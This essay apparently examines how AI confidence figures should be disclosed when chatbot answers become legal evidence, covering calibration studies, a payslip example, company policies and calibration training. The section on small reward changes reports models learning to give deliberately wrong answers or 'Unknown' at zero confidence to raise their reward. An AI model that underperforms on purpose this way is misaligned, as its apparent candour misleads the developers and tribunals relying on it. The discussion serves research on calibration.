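Asking was clearly better than agreement at picking out wrong answers. The study is small, though, because the number of mistakes matters more here than the number of questions, and DeepSeek made nine mistakes and Sonnet eight. If one DeepSeek mistake had received more confidence than every right answer instead of less, the AUROC would have fallen by a ninth, or 0.11. The questions were also trivia, so the results may not hold for medical files or leases.

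Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed only the wording of the second request. One version asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong. This change moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4.0 and 9.1 percent of the answers. If an agency had a person check every answer below 80 percent, the wording of the request would determine whether some claimants got that check. The provenance record should therefore include the exact request.

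Automatic marking had counted seven right answers as wrong, mostly because the model had phrased them differently from the answer key. In one case the key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight. Fixing these errors raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86 to 91 percent. A marking error makes a confident right answer look overconfident, so an opponent who receives a calibration figure should also be able to see how the tester marked the answers.

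### Agreement between samples is weak proof

An answer can be wrong even if a party shows a court that the model gave it four times. In the TriviaQA test, all three extra replies supported four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Sampling varies the wording, but the model can still repeat a misconception from its training in every reply.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a much larger study, shows the same problem on harder questions. It analysed 265,000 replies that 53 participants in a graduate course collected, mostly 50 replies to each question. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's replies to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the participants didn't record its exact version. In a smaller check with ten replies to each of 48 questions, the figure for Claude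 Opus 4.7 was 36 percent. Some questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make both figures too high.

A second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might hope. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on the same 14 of these questions, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Ding estimates that chance would have produced about five such matches.

Newer models reason before they answer, which can make agreement between answers less informative. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Turning on reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 30 to 49 percent for the larger Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so unanimous errors need not increase overall. But when a model still answers wrongly after reasoning, it is more likely to repeat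 the same wrong answer if asked again.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A single number for a long answer is hard to interpret. If a summary makes 25 claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is right is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. A reader who sees "95 percent" at the top may expect a summary without mistakes.

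In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and short factual articles, then split each text into separate claims. For every claim, they checked how many of ten further texts on the same subject supported it. This agreement identified wrong claims better than asking the model about each claim did, the reverse of the TriviaQA result. The best method in each test had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, close to what agreement achieved on the trivia questions, but asking did much worse than it had on those questions.

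One likely explanation is that models make different kinds of mistakes in the two tasks. A model that invents a minor detail in a biography, such as the year someone changed jobs, may invent a different year next time, so the samples disagree. It is more likely to repeat a popular misconception about who won a boxing match. If so, agreement between samples is more useful for catching invented details than for catching widely shared errors.

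Dropping the claims with the least support also made the texts more accurate. When the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, the share that were correct rose from 72 to about 90 percent. The scores were still poorly calibrated, and their expected calibration error was seldom below 0.1. An official can use them to decide which sentences of a summary to check first, but a court should not read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that the claim is right.

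Meyer and colleagues also asked DeepSeek for 100 biographical claims and its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92 percent for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 percent for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Five is a small sample, but a reader who saw 83 percent next to a false claim would have had little reason to doubt it.

### How well models do on harder and legal questions

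On average, models are too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, reports an average stated confidence of 88 percent when 79 percent of the answers were right. The gap depended heavily on difficulty because models lower their confidence too little on hard questions. They were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34 percent confidence on average, but the true chance of being right was under 10 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81 percent, and the true chance was 92 percent.

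ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. This can happen even to a model that knows a good deal. One that is right 70 percent of the time but always states 100 percent scores 0.30.

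Companies have since replaced many of these models, but tests on legal questions in 2026 found similar failures. Alrajeh (*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, 2026) asked three free models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. For the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, at least 94 percent of the direct answers were right. For the Saudi equivalent, the models were right 7 to 40 percent of the time. Their average stated confidence was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for made-up articles, so no confidence threshold could have caught most of the made-up articles without also rejecting most of the correct answers.

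John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 disputes under Indian contract law, adapted from real cases with the names removed, and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. The prompt told the chatbots to rule like a senior judge, which may have encouraged certainty. All three did worst on a group of ten cases about an area of law that Parliament amended in 2018.

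Sometimes the correct answer is that no available authority fits. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave six language models passages in which a court cites an earlier case and asked them to choose from a list what that case had decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir removed the correct choice and made "none of these" the right answer. The models chose a wrong holding 38 to 86 percent of the time. They ran at their lowest reasoning settings and might do better at higher ones.

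Demir also tested decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When no holding on the list was right, one of these models, Jev, chose one anyway only 30 percent of the time, but it also rejected a correct holding 26 percent of the time. Combining a decision model with a language model worked better than Ding's results would suggest. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all passages. However, the share of passages sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Requiring two different systems to agree is therefore a good filter, but they still agreed on a wrong citation in almost one passage in ten.

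### What 95 percent means once someone objects

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead a judge, because people do not dispute answers at random. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a benefits agency's model gives 1,000 answers and 95 percent of them are right. Claimants dispute 2 percent of the right answers, perhaps because they misread them, and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

| | All answers | Disputed | Not disputed |
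|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Share right | 95% | 49% | 97% |

The agency can truthfully say its model is right 95 percent of the time, but a judge who hears only the disputes sees 39 answers, 20 of them wrong.

The odds give the same result. Before anyone objects, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19. People are 20 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, so an objection raises the odds to 20 to 19. The model is as accurate as before, but the objection reflects information the claimant had and the model lacked, such as which doctor had treated her.

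The chance that a disputed answer is wrong depends on how often people dispute right and wrong answers. The agency's lawyer would therefore be wrong to argue that the chance of a mistake in the case before the court is only 5 percent, and the judge would be wrong to assume that every disputed answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If claimants had no help and challenged only 10 percent of the wrong answers, 5 wrong answers and 19 right ones would reach a hearing, so about a fifth of the disputed answers would be wrong. The model would look more reliable, but 45 wrong answers would go unchallenged instead of 30. If people disputed every answer that went against them, right or wrong, the disputed answers would be no worse than the rest.

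An agency can find out which of these situations it is in by recording how each dispute ends. "Of the 39 answers that claimants disputed last year, 20 were wrong" would be far more useful at a hearing than the overall 95 percent. It would still be an average, and the judge should not count the objection twice. If the claimant points to the nerve test on page 212, the judge can read the page and should decide the matter on what it shows, since the fact that she objected then adds almost nothing.

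If the disputed cases are also the hard ones, the results of Michael and colleagues suggest that the model's stated confidence will be furthest above its accuracy in the cases that judges see.

### What has to accompany the number

A confidence figure is meaningless unless the reader knows which claim it covers. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72 percent of its claims right but only 46 percent of its sentences, because a sentence counted as wrong if any claim in it was wrong. The reader also has to know what counted as right, and Liang and colleagues note that studies often leave this unstated. Copilot's three totals in *Weber* were within 0.3 percent of one another. All three might pass a test with a 1 percent tolerance, but at least two would fail a test that required the exact cent.

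A confidence figure can measure the chance that one particular reply is right or the share of replies to the same question that would be right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. If Copilot gets a fund's return right in seven runs out of ten, 70 percent measures how often it answers that question correctly. The printout in court came from one run, and details of that run, such as a failed web search, may justify a higher or lower figure for that answer.

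The figure also needs a description of its test set. Someone who tested the three models in Alrajeh's study only on the European law would have reported near-perfect accuracy, and a company in Riyadh that relied on that report would have received mostly invented citations to Saudi law. The description should include the type, number and difficulty of the questions, and the exact wording used to ask for the model's confidence.

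Finally, the number needs a date and a model version. Calibration can get worse in a newer model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in ConfidenceBench, behind Google's older 2.5 models. The law can change too, and a test from before an amendment cannot show how the model handles the new rule. With the date, an opponent can ask whether the deployer has changed the model since the test, and whether the law in the test was still in force when the model gave its answer.

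## Deciding when to disclose and writing the statement

Stating a confidence figure with its test set, date and model version takes several lines. Those lines are useful to someone preparing for a tribunal but not to someone converting a recipe to metric. A chatbot often can't distinguish the two, because people seldom explain why they want a calculation done, and some don't yet know that a dispute is coming.

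### When the disclosure should appear

A deployer could attach a disclosure to every answer, or only when the user mentions a proceeding such as an appeal. It could also base the decision on the type of task, since witness statements, damages calculations and incident reports often end up as evidence. If a product has a single purpose, such as drafting police reports, the deployer can require a disclosure every time.

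If the model discloses only when the user mentions a legal proceeding, it will miss the shop manager who writes up a customer's fall on the day it happens, months before anyone sues. A litigant can also avoid the disclosure by not mentioning the tribunal. If the model decides by type of task instead, it will cover the manager's report, but it will also add disclosures for law students and crime novelists.

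If a model adds a disclosure to every answer, everyone who needs it will get it, but people stop reading warnings they see all the time. Hospital software that warns about drug interactions has this problem. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easy to dismiss one that matters.

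The table compares the triggers for a general chatbot that gives a million answers, 2,000 of which later become evidence. All the figures are invented.

| Trigger | Disclosures shown | Future evidence covered | Users who read it | Covered and read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| User mentions a proceeding | 3,000 | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| Task type suggests one | 30,000 | 1,400 | 40% | 560 |
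| Either of these two signs | 31,500 | 1,600 | 40% | 640 |

With these numbers, disclosing on every answer would do better than the combined trigger only if at least 32 percent of users still read the statement. Nobody seems to have measured that share for chatbots, but a deployer could by trying both approaches.

The table counts only users, but a disclosure on a printout also informs the judge or official who reads it later. They lose this information for the 400 answers that the combined trigger misses. The deployer can reduce that loss by storing the provenance record for every answer, which takes up nobody's attention, and adding a small button labelled "prepare this for official use". A user who learns of a dispute a month later can then return to the conversation and get the full statement. If privacy rules out storage by the company, the user can keep the record instead.

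Disclosures can burden ordinary users, who mostly want an answer and dislike caveats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attribute the change to user feedback. But in the table the combined trigger adds a statement to only about 3 percent of answers, where it can replace the standard warning. The burden would be greatest for people without lawyers, who have to read the statement unaided, so they need the most useful line first, with the rest available.

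### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. The model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "If my calculations are correct", and avoid percentages unless the user or the product's developer asks for them.

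Avoiding percentages suits casual conversation, but it leaves a tribunal with nothing to check against a test. A deployer can change this by instructing the model to give figures. The deployer should also decide who can turn the disclosure off. OpenAI gives its rule on uncertainty the lowest of five levels of authority, so a user could override it just by asking for no caveats. A litigant who wants a printout without caveats has a reason to ask. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, so a benefits agency should put the disclosure requirement in the developer's instructions.

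Under another rule, the model should answer legal, medical and financial questions with information, leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and add a short disclaimer. This may protect a user who would otherwise act on bad advice, but it is as little help to a judge who reads the answer later as Copilot's advice was in *Weber*.

The October edition also limits what a model can reveal about its instructions. The model can usually share its model family, knowledge cutoff and available tools, but by default it keeps the text of hidden instructions private. Anyone who needs that text for a disclosure has to get it from the deployer.

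OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Deployers should check the October rules against the new text before relying on them. OpenAI concedes in the October edition that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic instead uses a constitution in training Claude. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the constitution contains some outright prohibitions but states all its other values broadly, with arguments for each. In the post announcing it, Anthropic describes "high standards of honesty" but gives no rule on how to phrase uncertainty or on legal evidence. Anthropic leaves some specific topics, such as medical advice, to separate guidelines.

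Anthropic generally favors judgment over rigid rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A model with good judgment might well mention that two payslips were illegible, even without a rule about payslips. But a fixed list of disclosures has an advantage when an answer may become evidence, because a reader who knows what the statement should include can notice what is missing.

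High-risk uses under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* include legal advice to an individual, decisions on the amount of a public benefit, and recommendations on the outcome of a civil or administrative case. For these uses, a qualified person must review the output and remain responsible for it. Anthropic's customer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the output, but does not have to identify the model.

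Anthropic exempts work in which the model applies a fixed formula and exercises no judgment about the individual. Adding up 26 amounts for an overpayment claim looks like such work, although someone or something must first use judgment to decide whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8.

### How people read hedges, numbers and explanations

A hedge can make readers more careful, but its wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the replies less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

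A disclosure should therefore describe what is uncertain about the particular answer. "I could not read two payslips" is likely to work better than "some documents may be hard to read", although the experiment varied only the grammatical person, not how specific the hedge was. The first person suits events in the conversation, but not an error rate that someone else measured.

Hedges are useful only if they appear on the less reliable answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' hedges did not reliably track their underlying certainty, and other work in which the hedges did not match what people expected. A model that chooses freely between "probably" and "I believe" may therefore imply a difference in certainty that has no basis.

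A deployer could instead link each phrase to a measured score. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a meta-analysis that gives the average probability people assign to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". People broadly agree on the order of such expressions. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 phrases attached to statements they could not verify, so their own knowledge would not affect the result. The average number rose steadily with the strength of the phrase.

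But an average can hide disagreement. If one member of a tribunal reads "likely" as 60 percent and another as 90, the average is 75, which neither had in mind. Research on climate reports suggests that giving a numerical range beside the word can help. The UN's climate panel assigns fixed numerical meanings to phrases such as "very likely", but readers often interpret them differently. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries came closer to the intended meanings when the range appeared next to the phrase.

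A disclosure should follow the same practice and also give the counts, as in "right on 1,940 of 2,000 payslips, or 97 percent". If nobody has run a test, it should state that rather than use "probably", which would suggest that someone had estimated the chance.

A disclosure should be short, with the full calculation in an attachment for anyone who wants to check it. Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to trust.

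Companies also have commercial reasons to express too much or too little confidence in a model's answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that speakers sometimes overstate or understate their confidence to influence the listener. A company may want its product to sound authoritative, and earlier studies reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found that hedges make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible. The same company may prefer to express a great deal of doubt in the small print to protect itself against lawsuits. The deployer should therefore settle the wording before anyone knows whether a particular answer will help or hurt the company.

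### Jurors and the look of science

In one exception among the studies in *From Delays to Densities*, readers rated descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy when they contained hedges. This supports another objection to disclosures, that they make weak evidence look scientific. A printout with an error rate and a model version may impress a juror more than the answer alone.

*How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) suggests that this can happen. Garrett and Mitchell varied what an examiner said about a match. People judged the suspect's guilt about the same whether the examiner simply declared a match or claimed near certainty. They gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted he might be wrong, but this admission had less effect when he also described the method of comparing prints. The description seems to have reassured people, even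 though it contained no evidence that this examiner was right.

Jurors may also start out trusting technical witnesses a good deal. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), 94 percent of 569 mock jurors gave a firearms examiner one of the top two credibility ratings. Of the 259 who also rated an expert on a matching algorithm, 97 percent gave that expert one of the top two ratings. These ratings had little room to rise, so they can't show whether an algorithm adds credibility. The algorithm also had its own expert witness, which a chatbot printout usually lacks.

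The objection is therefore strongest against details about method. A model version, temperature setting or hash code helps the other side's expert but can only impress a juror. Those details belong in the provenance record. The statement that jurors see should begin with what the model could not do and explain what any error rate means for the case. Giving jurors no statement would be worse, because they would have only a fluent answer and their own assumptions about computers.

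### A disputed overpayment and 26 payslips

Suppose a claimant receives a benefit every two weeks and has told the agency that her take-home pay is £300 a fortnight. For every pound she earns above that, the agency should pay her 50 pence less. The agency now claims she earned more than she declared and that it overpaid her by £1,430 over a year. She thinks the amount is too high. She uploads the agency's letter and photographs of her 26 payslips to a chatbot and asks it to calculate the overpayment for her tribunal hearing. The payslips for March 14 and July 4 are illegible. The benefit rule and all the figures are invented.

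The 24 legible payslips add up to £9,360, so the overpayment for those fortnights is

0.5 × (£9,360 − 24 × £300) = £1,080

The lowest legible payslip is for £310 and the highest is for £520. If the other two lie in that range, they add between £10 and £220, which makes the total between £1,090 and £1,300. A model that filled both gaps with the average of £390 without disclosing it would report £1,170.

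The table puts that answer, with a generic disclaimer, beside a specific disclosure.

| Item | Generic disclaimer | Specific disclosure | Who supplies the specific line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "The overpayment is £1,170." | "The 24 payslips I could read show an overpayment of £1,080. If the other two are in the same range, the total is between £1,090 and £1,300." | Model |
| Assumptions | None | "You told me you had declared £300 a fortnight. I assumed that the agency counts take-home pay." | Model |
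| Sources | None | "I used 24 payslips, listed here with the amount I read from each. I could not read March 14 or July 4. The 50p rule is on page 2 of the agency's letter." | Model, with a check by the deployer's software |
| Calculation tool | None | "A program did the arithmetic. Its code and output are attached." | Deployer |
| Unchecked steps | None | "I read each payslip once and compared none of them with a bank statement." | Model |
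| Confidence and its basis | "I can make mistakes." | "In an independent test in September 2026, this product misread 60 of 2,000 similar payslips. At that rate, about half of all sets of 24 contain a mistake." | Outside tester |
| What to save | None | "Download this file now. It holds the conversation, the photographs, the model version and the settings. We delete our copy after 30 days." | Deployer |
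| How to verify | "Please consult a qualified professional." | "Compare the 24 amounts with your payslips. For the two I could not read, ask your employer for copies or look up the payments on your bank statement." | Model |

The specific result is less definite than £1,170 but more useful to the tribunal. For the agency's £1,430 to be right, the two illegible payslips would have to account for £350 of overpayment. Her take-home pay would then have averaged £650 on those two dates, but no legible payslip shows more than £520. She might have worked extra shifts, so the true figure could still fall outside the range. Two lines on a bank statement could show what she was paid, but someone reading the generic version would have no reason to look for them.

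The October edition of the *Model Spec* supports the line about the illegible payslips. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. OpenAI wants the model to reply that it can't quite make out the label, and counts guessing that the pills are ibuprofen as a violation. The model might still guess at a payslip without mentioning it, so the deployer's software should check that the program used the 24 amounts in the list.

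The confidence line has to come from someone who has tested the product. If the misreading rate is 3 percent and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 24 readings are right is 0.97²⁴, or about 48 percent. Mistakes probably cluster in bad photographs, in which case more sets would be free of them. The disclosure includes the chance of a mistake in a set of 24 because few claimants would work it out, and because one mistake can matter. Reading £340 as £840 would add £250 to the overpayment.

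If nobody has tested the product, the deployer should replace that line with "Nobody has tested how often this product misreads payslips." It should not let the model supply its own percentage. The line covers only the reading of payslips; the tribunal decides whether the agency may recover the money at all.

On a phone, the claimant could first see the result and the advice on checking, then open the other lines if she wanted. The printed version for the tribunal should include all eight lines.

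### Whether a disclosure protects the company

Another objection to disclosures is that they shield companies from liability. If the claimant lost her appeal because the chatbot misread a figure, and she sued its maker, the maker's lawyer would point out that the disclosure had told her to compare the amounts with her payslips. A Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, supports the objection. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had warned users that the output could be wrong, both in general terms and in the conversation itself.

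Courts do not always expect users to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong refund rule and a link to a page with the correct one. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason the customer should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

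A generic warning is usually the easier way for the company to protect itself, because it covers every possible error and commits the company to nothing. A specific disclosure contains facts that the company can get wrong. If the product failed a later test and the company kept displaying the September result, the claimant could use the disclosure as evidence against the company. She would also have the list of amounts, which shows exactly where the mistake occurred.

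A poorly worded disclosure could shift blame onto the people who relied on the answer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the fault for an injury among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. A third of them gave the AI system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked jurors to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved the AI's share to the victim and the user.

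In many US states, an injured person who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing, so even a small shift in fault can matter a great deal. On a loss of $100,000, a rise in the victim's share from 45 to 51 percent would reduce the award from $55,000 to zero. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, learning about such a rule rarely changed how mock jurors assigned fault, so a victim could not count on a jury to soften the rule's effect.

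That experiment gives a reason to keep blame out of disclosures, although it did not test them. "The AI could not read two payslips" is a useful fact, but "the AI is responsible for any errors" blames something that can't pay compensation. "You are responsible for checking this answer" is worse, because it reads like an agreement to bear the loss. The statement should identify the company that runs the product and tell the claimant how to check the figures, without assigning responsibility for mistakes. Legislators who require disclosures could also specify that receiving one does not waive any claim.

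## Training a model to disclose accurately

The model writes five of the eight lines in the payslip disclosure, including the one about the two payslips it could not read. Ordinary training can make that line less likely to appear. Suppose a developer shows a model a blurred payslip and gives 1 point for the right amount, but none for a wrong amount or for "I can't read this". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and the admission scores 0, so over thousands of such questions the model learns to guess.

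*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models still make confident false statements, despite developers' efforts to stop them, because they are marked in a way that rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that admits uncertainty scores below an otherwise identical model that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

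Some of these errors start earlier, when the model first trains on large text collections. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it can only memorise them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. The model may make similar errors about rarely discussed statutes. Later training could teach it to leave such details out, but marking answers only as right or wrong rewards it for supplying them.

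According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Using another language model as the grader makes this worse.

Kalai and colleagues would have each test question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

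*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess at the payslip with a 10 percent chance of being right would lose 8 points on average. Such a test teaches a model when to answer, but a tribunal also needs to know how likely the answer is to be right.

### A reward that peaks at the true probability

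In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence along with each answer and included the Brier score in the reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

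reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer at 90 percent confidence scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10 percent confidence scores −0.01, so the model loses very little by being wrong if it reports low confidence.

Let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. (The earlier discussion of the Brier score used *p* and *q* the other way round.) A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*², so the expected reward is

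*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is therefore highest, at *p*², when the model states the true probability. If *p* is 0.7, stating 70 percent gives an expected reward of 0.49, stating 50 percent gives 0.45, and stating 100 percent gives 0.40.

Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone, which is the formula without its first *c*, would not ensure this. An answer with an accurate confidence of 70 percent would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

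This reward is closely related to the tests with a stated threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging such a test over many thresholds produces rewards of this type. The formula above results if each threshold *t* has the weight 2(1 − *t*) and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is higher than the threshold. Adding up the weighted scores for thresholds from 0 to *q* gives 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. A single confidence figure therefore covers every threshold a court or agency might choose.

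### Results when the evidence is incomplete

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA collection. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. A question with a needed paragraph removed resembles a benefits file with a missing page. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other collections covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

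| Measure | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (ECE), similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Telling right from wrong (AUROC), similar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other collections | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other collections | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
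| Telling right from wrong, other collections | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other collections, training with the usual reward worsened calibration, while training with the new one roughly halved the error. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even after the new training, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

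In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in a different algebraic form. Before training, the model gave 88.6 percent of its wrong answers with confidence above 70 percent. After training, it did so for 3.9 percent. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, so the model made about as many mistakes but expressed high confidence in far fewer of them.

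They also trained a version to write the word "uncertain" as a marker during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without. From these numbers, marking pays whenever the chance of being right is below about 57 percent:

3.5*p* > 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so *p* < 4/7

Training raised the share of wrong answers that carried a marker from 38 to 59 percent across six collections. Such a marker could help a model write the line about unchecked steps, but its absence does not show that a step is sound. Whoever sets the points also decides how doubtful a step must be before the reader gets a warning.

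### How a small change teaches deliberate mistakes

Tan and colleagues investigated what happens when developers get the reward slightly wrong. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the weight of the Brier term. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a problem would earn −0.12 by trying and stating 30 percent confidence, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

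The researchers found this behaviour when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model. On one collection of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy from between 39 and 53 percent, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On questions with missing sources, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent for easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent for hard ones. On another mathematics collection, accuracy barely changed. We can tell from the formula that giving up can earn a higher reward, but not whether a particular model will learn to do it. With the Brier term at its original weight, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only to be right.

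Some of the models that gave up replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In a disclosure, this would look like candour. An agency that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, even if the model could have read many of the pages it called unclear. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy as well as calibration and check some of the "Unknown" answers against the file.

A reward can also make a model lean toward caution. One reward in the study gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The expected reward is still highest when the model states the true probability, but if the truth is 70 percent, stating 80 lowers it more than stating 60. Rewards of this kind generally reduced overconfidence in the experiments. In legal use, however, a figure that is too low can also mislead a tribunal, to the disadvantage of the party whose evidence is sound. The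 reward above also left accuracy on one set of easy mathematics problems at 33 percent, compared with 53 percent for the usual reward. It is better to train for the true probability and let the tribunal decide how cautious to be.

Rewarding "I don't know" directly is also hard, because a fixed bonus may be too large for one question and too small for another. *UCPO*, a 2026 training method, adjusts this reward as the model changes and according to each question's difficulty.

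### Reasoning models that keep stating high confidence

Reasoning models respond less well to this training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses stated a confidence below 50 percent, and most used one of a few high values even when the answer was wrong. Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the Brier reward lowered its calibration error but did not improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

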